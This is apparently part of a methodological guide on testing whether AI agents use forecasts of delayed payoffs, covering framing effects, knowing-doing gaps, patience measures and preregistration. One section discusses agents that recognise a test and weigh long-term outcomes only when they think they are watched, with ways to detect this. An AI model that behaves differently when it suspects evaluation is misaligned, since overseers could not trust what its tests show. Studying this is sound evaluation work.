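An agent may understand and believe a forecast but change its choice for a reason other than the new information in it. The wording may draw the agent's attention to an outcome it already knew about, or hint at which option the experimenter hopes it will pick. Both people and language models respond to such cues.

### Adding "and nothing later"

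Studies of patience often ask people to choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, such as $4.30 today or $7.50 in 22 days. People become more patient when the wording states that each option pays nothing on the other date, even though this is obvious. *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, by Gross, Magen and Dweck, describes the experiment, first published in 2008, that gave this effect its name. One online sample made hypothetical choices, and another chose between real payments. Some people saw the usual wording, while others saw "$4.30 today and $0 in 22 days, or $0 today and $7.50 in 22 days". People who saw the zeros made fewer impulsive choices.

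The original effect was large, at 0.84 standard deviations. *The Beauty of the Zero* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replicated it in all three of its studies, with 2,440 people, but the combined estimate was smaller, at 0.52.

In *The Value of Nothing*, Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2016) found across eight studies that people became more patient when a later zero was added to the early payment (stating that they would get nothing later). Adding an earlier zero to the late payment (stating that they would get nothing now) made no difference. They suggest that people are already aware that waiting means giving up money now, but think less about what they give up later if they take the money now. Decision times fit this explanation, since the later zero made people take substantially longer to choose, while the earlier zero had little or no effect.

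*Can asymmetric subjective opportunity cost effect explain impatience in intertemporal choice?* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first of these studies with 1,730 people in China. People chose the later payment 31.1% of the time with the usual wording, and 41.6% of the time when the early option also stated that it would pay zero at the later date. When the researchers moved both payments back by 100 days, people chose the later one 52.4% of the time with the usual wording, and mentioning the zero no longer had a clear effect. The researchers excluded anyone who always chose the early payment or always chose the later one, so the figures leave out the most and least patient people.

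Discounting can't explain the effect, because a payment of zero is worth 0 × γ⁵ = 0 whatever the discount factor. People also already know about the zero. If Read and colleagues are right, stating it makes people give it more weight.

This matters for options A and B because the forecast includes the same phrase in "A pays 10 now and nothing later." Some agents may switch to B because of the last three words. To test this, the experimenter can omit those words from the forecast in other runs and change nothing else. The payment rules in every prompt must already make clear that A pays nothing later, or the phrase will give the agent new information. If the phrase accounts for much of the switch, the agent probably knew about the later outcomes but gave them too little weight, so a simulator would add little.

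The effect may be hard to detect in language models, because they are already patient on questions like these. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave four models a standard questionnaire and estimated k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve, per day of delay. The models' k was between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At 0.0016, an agent would choose the later payment in 13 of the 15 choices that Shen and colleagues used, so adding a zero could switch it to the later payment in at most two. The effect would be easier to measure with payments that leave the agent close to indifferent.

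### What retirement projections changed

*What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2013) describes a field experiment that gave people forecasts of their own savings. It covered 16,881 University of Minnesota employees, who could make voluntary contributions on top of a compulsory pension. The researchers randomly assigned whole departments to receive one of three brochures or nothing, and compared contributions in October 2010, before the mailing, with those in May 2011. The table shows differences from the group that received nothing, in which 4.1% of employees changed their contribution.

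| Group | Contents of the brochure | Share who changed their contribution | Change in yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | General advice and steps for signing up | +0.8 points | +$36 |
| Balance | The same, plus the extra savings at retirement that extra contributions would produce | +1.4 points | +$60 |
| Income | The same, plus the extra yearly income in retirement | +1.2 points | +$85 |

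Only the income group clearly saved more than employees who received nothing. But it did not clearly save more than the planning group, whose brochure contained no projections and served as a placebo. Goda and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the mailing itself caused the whole increase, by reminding people about the plans or making it easier to sign up.

The researchers also randomly varied the assumptions behind the projections. Some employees saw what an extra $50, $100 or $250 per pay period would produce, and others saw the results for $100, $200 and $500. Those who saw the larger examples raised their yearly saving by $104 more on average, although the examples did not affect what a given contribution would earn. Projections based on retirement at 67 also led to more saving than those based on retirement at 65. Changing the assumed return between 3%, 5% and 7% made no detectable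 difference.

The last result does not show that employees ignored the forecast, because a higher return has two effects that may cancel out. It makes each dollar saved more valuable, which is a reason to save more, but it also lets people reach a given income by saving less. The same problem makes it hard to infer what employees believed before they saw the forecast. *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?* (2014), a summary of the trial, concludes that people tend to overestimate the retirement income their saving will generate. People who learn that they will get less than they thought may save more to make up the difference. In the choice between A and B, by contrast, learning that B pays less can only make B less attractive.

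One result does fit the logic of the foresight test. The income brochure had less effect on people who agreed more strongly, in a follow-up survey, that one should live for today. For each standard deviation of agreement, the effect on yearly saving was $208 smaller, compared with an average effect of about $400 among respondents. We would expect this if forecasts mainly help people who already care about the future. But only about 22% of employees answered the survey, which came after the mailing.

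The trial shows that sending people projections along with practical help can increase saving. It is much weaker evidence that they saved too little because they lacked foresight.

A trial in Chile made a closer comparison. Both groups received information about three ways to increase their pensions, but one group saw projected amounts for their own pensions and the other saw average effects as percentages, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Personalized Pension Projections on Savings Behavior in Chile*. J-PAL's *Personalizing Information to Improve Retirement Savings in Chile* reports that the personal projections increased voluntary saving, but the effect faded. The groups still differed in two ways, because the personal information was also given in amounts of money instead of percentages.

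Experimenters can also express a distant outcome as a lump sum or as regular payments. Smyrnis, Bateman and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated Saving*, compared these formats in an online experiment with ten saving decisions. People who saw both their projected balance and projected income saved significantly more than people who saw only their current balance. In a related trial with a large Australian pension plan, Smyrnis and colleagues found that showing both projections increased voluntary saving within a year. For an agent, the two formats can also mean different payment dates, so the experimenter should choose the one that matches when the rewards arrive.

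### Gains and losses

The same outcome can be worded as a gain or a loss. In one scenario from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), models chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version described the certain option as 400 people dying. Models could sometimes open information cards about the two options before choosing. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often they chose the certain option under the loss wording than under the gain wording.

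| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

More information usually made the wording matter less, but not reliably. Part of the drop may have come from other changes, because the prompt's format also changed when cards became available, and most of the cards described drawbacks of the gamble. For a model that read them, those drawbacks favored the certain option under either wording. A foresight test can have the same problem if the forecast describes the drawbacks of A in more detail than those of B.

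These models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That difference may depend on the task. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice about decisions such as medical treatments and investments. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The advice changed in 32.4% of cases overall, with rates of 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

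Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse. An agent choosing between A and B has no "uncertain" option, so the 32.4% figure is a poor guide to how often wording would reverse its choice. In a further test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. A forecast can use a similar form by stating both chances, as in "There is a 30% chance of a breakdown and a 70% chance of no breakdown."

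Both studies concern risk, not delay, but the wording of a loss could also distort a test of patience. In the maintenance example, skipping saves 10 today and costs 30 five days later. An agent that weighs gains and losses equally does the maintenance if

30γ⁵ > 10,

so its discount factor has to exceed about 0.80. If the word "lose" makes the agent count the 30 double, the threshold falls to about 0.70. An agent with a discount factor of 0.75 would then do the maintenance after reading "you lose 30" but might skip it after reading that maintenance "keeps 30 in your account". Some models may not weigh losses more heavily at all. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found little sign of it in Qwen-3-4B when the model reasoned before choosing.

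### Vivid words, round numbers and order

The same model was much easier to influence with emotion. When told it felt afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average. When told it felt angry, it gambled more, including on bad bets. Tak and colleagues found that even mild wording had extreme effects. A forecast that calls a breakdown "terrifying" may have less effect because it doesn't assign the agent a feeling, but neutral wording such as "the machine breaks down, which costs 30" avoids the risk.

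Small details of the numbers can also affect people's choices. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found that 25 of 26 experiments on rewording rewards had positive results. In three of them, people discounted less when they saw amounts like $11.72 than when they saw amounts like $11.00. A forecast should therefore use the same number of decimal places for every payment.

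An agent may also favour whichever option comes first. Suppose it picks the first option in 30% of runs regardless of the payments, and in the other runs picks B 40% of the time without the forecast and 90% with it. If B always comes first, the observed shares are 58% and 93%. If each option comes first in half of the runs, they are 43% and 78%. In both designs, the forecast appears to raise B's share by 35 points, though the increase is 50 points in the runs where the agent considers the payments. Balancing the order gives a fairer estimate of how often the agent picks B, but it doesn't correct this underestimate of the forecast's effect. If the order differs between conditions, the habit can also create a false effect. Chandramouli and Gernand avoided this false effect by choosing the order at random in every run.

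### When the agent guesses what the experimenter wants

A forecast can also act as a hint. If a prompt mentions a payment five steps away, an agent might infer that the user wants it to wait. Tak and colleagues describe a model that similarly treats emotional wording as a request. It works out that a gamble is worth more, then avoids it because "the user wants me to show fear".

Prompts can also change how patient models appear. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' choices changed between prompts emphasising the future and prompts emphasising the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. The questionnaire study in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that giving two Qwen models the persona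 of a heroin user raised k by a factor of about 1.6. A discount factor inferred from such answers may reflect the role more than the agent's usual preferences.

The experimenter can measure how much a hint contributes by adding a condition that gives a hint, such as "This task is about patience," but no outcomes. If the hint alone moves as many agents to B as the forecast does, the forecast may be working as a hint. The experimenter can also pair a true forecast that favours B with the opposite hint, "We prefer quick results." An agent that then picks A may be following the experimenter's apparent wishes, but it may also have read the hint as a change in its goal. The prompt should therefore repeat that the goal is the largest total payoff.

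The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Two options with a short list of payments look more like a psychology experiment than ordinary work. Chandramouli and Gernand note that well-known framing problems may appear in models' training data, and they could not check whether any model had been trained on their own scenarios. The marshmallow test that Bogdanov and colleagues gave to agents is even more famous, and a model that recognises it has probably also learned that people admire those who wait.

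The reversed condition catches an agent that always chooses to wait, but it can't catch one that pays attention to long-term totals only when it thinks someone is testing it. That agent picks B in the normal environment and A in the reversed one, exactly as a far-sighted agent would. It might still choose badly in real work. The experimenter can look for this in three ways:

- Ask a separate copy of the agent, just before the choice, what it thinks the prompt is for.
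- Put the same choice in the middle of a longer, realistic task, and compare the results with those from the bare list of options.
- Tell the agent truthfully in half of the runs that this is a test.

If the forecast has more effect when the agent is told it is being tested, then knowing about the test affects how the agent uses the forecast. If telling the agent makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test in every run, even without being told.

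### Varying the wording without changing the facts

The best protection against wording effects is to write the same forecast in several ways and check that the result stays the same. The experimenter can vary four features independently, with two options for each, which gives 16 versions.

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Later zero | "A pays 10 now." | "A pays 10 now and nothing later." |
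| Gain or loss | "If you choose B, you get 20 after five steps." | "If you choose A, you miss the 20 that B pays after five steps." |
| Order | A comes first | B comes first |
| Labels | "Option A" and "Option B" | "Option K" and "Option M" |

Labels such as "the quick option" and "the patient option" would suggest an answer.

More wordings are usually worth more than more runs of one wording. Suppose the share of agents choosing B varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of s. With m wordings and N runs in total, the standard error of the average share p is roughly

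√(s² / m + p(1 − p) / N).

If s is 10 percentage points and p is one half, 960 runs of a single wording give a standard error of about 10 points. Spreading the same runs over 16 wordings reduces the standard error to about 3 points. Each wording should have the same number of runs in every condition. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote paraphrases for only half of their scenarios, and their conclusions about GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o depended partly on whether they included the paraphrases.

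The experimenter should also mix in decisions where waiting earns nothing extra. The early payment can be larger in some, and in others both payments can arrive at the same time and differ only in amount. Forecasts then accompany many kinds of decision, so their presence no longer suggests that the experimenter wants patience. An agent can do well across the set only by reading the payments.

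## When the choice does not change

Suppose an agent passes the comprehension checks, reports that it expects B to yield 20 after five steps, and still picks A. A lack of foresight cannot explain this choice. The agent may give later outcomes so little weight that it prefers A. Or it may have a knowing-doing gap, where it correctly judges B to be better but picks A anyway.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An agent with a short-horizon preference needs training that makes it give more weight to later outcomes, or firmer instructions to do so. An agent with a knowing-doing gap already judges the options correctly, so it may be enough to change how it reasons or how it submits its choice. In both cases the agent is not following its instructions, because every prompt states that the aim is the largest total.

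### Correct reasoning, greedy action

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons without knowing their average rewards. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the agent has rarely tried. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemma2 27B write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 problems of 50 steps each.

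They counted the model as knowing what to do if its reasoning gave the highest score to the right button, which happened 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it took the greedy action, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this share at 64%.)

By these definitions, the greedy action is a mistake only when the highest-scoring button is one the model has never pressed. The result is therefore about reluctance to try something new. An agent choosing between A and B doesn't need to try anything new, because the forecast lists all the payments. Another of the paper's results is more encouraging for the test: the model did almost as well as UCB when it had tried every button once at the start.

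Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma2 on their own reasoning, rewarding reasoning that led to good actions. After training, the models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the smallest one tried more of the buttons. They concluded that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) gives figures for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it to read scientific papers. On a bandit problem with three buttons, the share of correct reasoning that led to the correct action rose from 41.6% to 50.3%. The gain is modest, since random presses would be right a third of the time, and the model reasoned correctly in fewer than 17% of steps even after training.

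Letting a model reason before it acts can make a much bigger difference. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) includes a set of tasks that always require an external tool. For these tasks, the paper reports the share of cases where a model judged this need correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For Qwen3-235B, the result was 42.6 percentage points without extended reasoning and 2.0 with it. Both mismatches could still occur with extended reasoning, since equal numbers of each cancel out, but correct judgement followed by wrong action was clearly no longer the main problem.

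The gap also appears in newer models, though less often. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, models mentioned the correct next step but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. These figures may overstate the gap, because a model can mention a treatment without concluding that it is best. Often the guidelines allowed several treatments, and the model listed the correct one but asked for more information instead of committing to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed more readily, but often to the wrong treatment, so a small gap does not guarantee good decisions.

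*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another cause. Sometimes the best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities, and a model may know those probabilities but be unable to follow them. This can't explain why a model chooses A, because B is always the better option.

### Noticing a problem without solving it

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) looked for the gap in a longer task, where an agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The agent can't directly see six changing conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, but a weekly report contains unreliable signs of them. Each week the agent places an order and must write down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

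A high final cost could mean that the agent missed the problems or that it noticed them and responded badly. To tell these apart, Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with a reference policy that sees only what the agent sees. If the policy also saw the hidden conditions, the agent's extra cost would partly reflect information it never had. The policy uses Bayes's rule to estimate the hidden conditions, simulates about 200 possible futures for each of several actions, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. It still has one advantage, because it knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

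The skill score compares the agent with this policy and with a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the signs:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference policy. In one run, costs were $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the reference policy and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5, which gives the model a score of 0.26. The table shows results over 50 simulated histories, with one run per model on each. The last two columns give the share of troubled weeks in which stock ran out.

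| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Ran out, problem named that week | Ran out, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but two did worse than a rule that ignores the signs. Deb and Krishnan define the knowing-doing rate as the share of correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage. They warn against ranking models by it, because the weeks with problems bad enough to detect were also the hardest to get through without a shortage. The rate also doesn't measure overreaction, since an agent can avoid shortages by paying far too much for protection. Judging by their logs, the two weakest models seem to have done this.

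Naming a problem is also much easier than identifying the best action. During one port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported the congestion but stopped ordering by sea, on the grounds that 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion, and the run ended with four weeks of empty shelves. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. Claude seems to have misjudged when its stock would arrive, which is a failure of foresight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake and ordered too much when a canal closed for two weeks. It ordered 80 units when 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week, and it kept paying for the response after the canal reopened.

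Telling the agent the consequences of its options could show how much of this is a knowing-doing gap. The reference policy already simulates the results of each order, so the experimenter could give the agent the expected cost in each later week. If the agent then ordered sensibly, its earlier problem was bad forecasting. If it named the cheapest order but placed a different one, it would have a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense.

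### Looking for the gap inside the model

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap from a model's internal activity. They studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate where the model took itself to be, they trained probes, small classifiers that read information from its internal activity. They estimated how much it valued each position from the moves it chose. The gap for a decision is then

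gap = value of the best move − value of the chosen move,

with both values averaged over the positions where the model might take itself to be. The average gap was 0.467 when the experimenters made the model move at once, and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes located the model less precisely after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

The figures depend heavily on the estimated values, which are unreliable. These values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on the same scale. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because the values were inferred from the model's choices, and a large gap may only mean that the inferred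 values are wrong.

In a second measurement, which doesn't need the estimated values, the experimenters checked at points during the reasoning which move the model favoured and asked it six questions about the grid. In 161 cases, the model switched from favouring a best move to favouring a worse one. In 66 of these, it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the switch, so it could still describe its immediate surroundings, though the questions didn't test whether it could identify the route to the goal. The grid-world cases in which the model walked into a wall it had just reported are more direct evidence, but there were only three, all chosen from known failures.

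A model's choice can also depend on the last thing written in its reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move 9.6% of the time.

A simpler measure needs no access to the model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model gets with the payoff it could have got by acting on its own beliefs. An agent that expects B to yield 20 later but takes A gets 10 when it could have had 22, a gap of 12. An impatient agent with the same belief would have the same gap, so the experimenter has to measure time preference separately to tell the two agents apart.

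### Measuring patience directly

A choice between $100 now and $105 in a year requires no forecasting, because the question states both amounts and both dates. If the agent understands and believes these terms, its answer depends on how it weighs the delay.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the later amount in small steps, repeated each question 20 times, and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. For each model, they found the yearly interest rate that best fitted its choices. A reliability score measures how closely the choices followed a single rate, with 1 as a perfect fit.

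The researchers also checked whether the models could apply the user's interest rate when the prompt stated it. The later amounts were close to the point where the two options were equally good. The 15 models tested this way were right 94% to 100% of the time, so an inability to do the calculation is unlikely to explain their other choices.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives B's value at each rate if every step lasted a year, compared with 10 for A.

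| Model | Yearly interest rate | Reliability | Accuracy with a given rate | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 97% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% | 13.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% | 18.5 |

Even the least patient of the 16 models, with a measured discount rate of 11.4%, would choose B unless each step lasted more than 1.6 years. If a similar model picks A when each step is a day or a week, the patience it showed in the questionnaire can't explain the choice.

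The comparison is rough because the rates may have little to do with how a model values the future. Someone who receives $100 now can earn interest on it, so a good adviser would recommend waiting only if the later payment were larger by at least about the market rate of interest. Points in a game earn no interest, so a model might treat them differently.

The questionnaire in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found less patience than *EconEvals* did. The paper reports k values three to eight times lower than people's, so a payment six months away is worth roughly 56% to 77% of its face value. At the rates in *EconEvals*, it would be worth 94% to 98%. The studies used different models and questions, so neither range is a good estimate for another agent.

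A model can choose the later payment without weighing the delay. If it picks the larger number and ignores the date, it will look perfectly patient in an ordinary questionnaire. In another part of the same study, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline by which they needed the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

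Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B made choices that no discount factor below 1 can describe. They varied the delay and the extra amount paid for waiting, and estimated how much extra would make the model indifferent between waiting and not waiting. An agent that discounts should need more for a longer delay, but this model needed less. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although it discounted little over short delays. Summarising choices like Qwen3-4B's with any discount factor is misleading.

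### Giving in after waiting

The marshmallow experiments that Bogdanov and colleagues ran are also hard to explain by discounting. After t of the 20 steps, an agent with a constant discount factor should keep waiting if

2γ²⁰⁻ᵗ > 1.

The left side grows as the end approaches, so an agent patient enough to wait at the start should wait at every later step. The same holds for the hyperbolic curve, because the smaller reward is always available immediately and the larger one keeps getting closer.

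Yet roughly two thirds of the agents that took the early reward had first chosen to wait at least once. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 6.2% of agents took it at the first opportunity and 17.6% took it at some point (their counts give 16.6%). The agents' stated reasons also changed. In the first six steps, 42.6% cited impulse or craving. In the last six, 42.4% cited costs and benefits and 19.7% cited fatigue, even though little waiting remained.

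Random mistakes could explain much of this. An agent that takes the early reward by mistake in 1% of steps has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps. A task that repeatedly offers the early reward can therefore make occasional random mistakes look like impatience, so a single choice between A and B measures preference better.

The role assigned in the prompt matters even more. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which 24.1% of the agents took the early reward. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 66. When the prompt assigned neither an age nor a liking for marshmallows, nearly every agent waited to the end. Making agents question themselves before each choice raised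 the odds of giving in by 42%, so requiring reflection doesn't reliably make agents more patient.

### Whose preference is it?

These results leave open whether a model has a time preference of its own. It may instead give the answer it predicts the user wants, or the answer a typical person would give. In one exchange that Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce, a model attributed its answer to "a model of common human decision-making". Its explanation was that it had recognised a standard experiment on patience and estimated a discount rate that people often show in such experiments. Models can't always report accurately how they reached an answer, so this explanation may be wrong. If it is right, the questionnaire measured what the model had learned about people.

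Fish and colleagues also found evidence of stability when they repeated their questions with 36 different names for the user. Differences between the six models they tested explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. More recent models also tended to make more consistent choices. But a name contains little information about how patient someone is, unlike an instruction to play a child who craves marshmallows.

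Many current models probably respond consistently to a given prompt, but their patience probably depends on whom they think they are choosing for. The experimenter should therefore measure patience with the same system instructions, role and units as in the main test. If the agent manages a shop for an owner in the main test, a questionnaire about what it would personally like to receive may not measure the patience it applies when choosing for the owner.

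### Varying the delay and the amount

The most informative follow-up is to find how large B's late payment must be before the agent switches. With a delay of n steps, an agent with discount factor γ should switch once that payment exceeds 8 / γⁿ. The table gives this amount for three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 3 steps | Delay of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
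| 0.8 | 10 | 15.6 | 24.4 |
| 0.6 | 13.3 | 37 | 103 |

Two switching points are enough to estimate the discount factor, and a third tests the estimate. If an agent switches at 13.3 with a delay of one step and at 37 with a delay of three, then γ² = 13.3/37, so γ is about 0.6. The agent should then switch at about 103 with a delay of five. If it does, a short-horizon preference is a good explanation of its choices. If its switching points rise with the delay but don't fit a constant discount factor, the experimenter can try the hyperbolic curve.

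An agent that automatically takes the larger immediate payment will pick A however much B pays later. A very impatient agent may also keep picking A when the delay is five steps, so the experimenter needs short delays to tell the two apart. With a delay of one step, even an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 should switch to B at a payment of 80. The experimenter should also include a version in which B pays all 22 immediately. An agent that still picks A there has a problem unrelated to time, such as a habit of choosing the first option.

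### Stating the goal

An agent may pick A because it overlooked the goal or took "the largest total" to mean the largest total after discounting. The experimenter can repeat the goal just before the choice and add that a point counts the same whenever it arrives. If the agent then switches to B, it was able to set its own preference aside but had not understood that it should.

A stricter version gives the agent a discount factor to apply, much as Fish and colleagues gave models an interest rate. The agent should pick B with a factor of 0.95, which makes B worth 17.5, and A with a factor of 0.7, which makes B worth only 5.4. An agent that chooses correctly in both cases can act on a stated preference, which makes a general knowing-doing gap unlikely. An agent that calculates 17.5 for B but picks A either has a gap or is disregarding the instruction.

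Letting the agent reason for longer is a less useful test, because it can change the agent's preference as well as narrow a knowing-doing gap. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that reasoning made one small model favour immediate rewards more strongly and made a larger one more patient. A switch to B after longer reasoning therefore fits both explanations.

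### Letting someone else carry out the choice

In the last follow-up, the agent only names an option and a program carries it out. The prompt might read, "Name the option you want. A program will select it, and the payments will count towards your total as before." An impatient agent should name A because the payments still count towards its own total, but an agent that has trouble carrying out its decision should name B.

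The experimenter should not change who benefits. If the agent chooses for a client who wants the largest total, even a very impatient agent has good reason to name B, so the answer shows only that it can compare the options, which the comprehension check already tests. The experimenter should also run this version in the reversed condition, in case the agent names B whenever someone else will carry out the choice.

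| Follow-up | Short-horizon preference | Knowing-doing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raise B's late payment | Switches at a payment that rises with the delay | May pick A at any payment |
| Give a discount factor of 0.95 | Picks B if it follows the instruction | Calculates that B is better, may pick A |
| Let a program carry out the choice | Names A | Names B |

An agent can have both problems, so the experimenter should compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose an agent names B in 70% of runs when a program will carry out the choice, but takes B in only 45% when it acts for itself. Difficulty in acting would then account for about 25 of the 55 percentage points by which it takes A. The 30% of runs in which it names A could reflect impatience or random variation, and the switching points would help to distinguish the two.

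## A complete study worked through with numbers

Suppose an experimenter wants to know why an agent that runs small businesses keeps taking early gains that lead to larger losses later. The study below and all its results are invented.

The experimenter writes 1,000 scenarios, each with its own business, payments and delay. In every scenario, the agent chooses once between a short-term and a long-term option, and a program takes all later actions. The experimenter assigns the scenarios at random to five groups of 200 and runs each one once. Two groups use a changed environment, where the late payment is so small that the short-term option is better. When an option has no later payment, half of the forecasts and placebo texts include a phrase such as "and nothing later", and half leave it out.

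| Environment | Added text | Chose the long-term option |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 30% |
| Normal | Placebo | 36% |
| Normal | Supplied consequences | 66% |
| Changed | None | 25% |
| Changed | Supplied consequences (the reversed condition) | 12% |

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The experimenter should decide how to analyse these results before collecting them, because rerunning an agent with a slightly different prompt costs almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in several ways, including the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could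 have reported a strong effect in either direction.

Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. For this study, the plan could contain four rules:

- The main result is the share of long-term choices with supplied consequences minus the share with the placebo, in the normal environment.
- The experimenter will conclude that limited foresight contributed only if the 95% interval for this difference lies entirely above 10 points, both wordings show a difference of at least 10 points, and the forecast does not raise the share of long-term choices in the changed environment.
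- An answer that names neither option counts as a failure to choose the long-term option.
- Every trial stays in the main analysis, whatever the comprehension and belief checks show.

The plan can also include a pilot, as long as it states in advance how the experimenter will use the results. For example, if the agent picks the long-term option in more than 70% of pilot runs, the experimenter will lengthen the delays.

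Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose the stricter rule of running the final test on the first suitable model released after the plan. They tried this on two tasks where they knew any apparent effect was false. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before such text was common. Prompts that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other.

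The rule suits claims about language models in general, but it is less suited to a foresight test of one model. The reviews from 2020 were written by people regardless of which model read them, whereas foresight can differ between models. An effect that disappears on the next model may therefore still be a true finding about the earlier one. An experimenter who cares about one model can instead keep the final scenarios out of the pilot.

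### The effect of the content

The forecast group chose the long-term option 36 points more often than the group with no added text. The effect of the content is the difference from the placebo:

66 − 36 = 30 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for the uncertainty. A share p from n independent scenarios has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). For the difference between two groups, the standard error is

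√(0.66 × 0.34 / 200 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 21 to 39 points.

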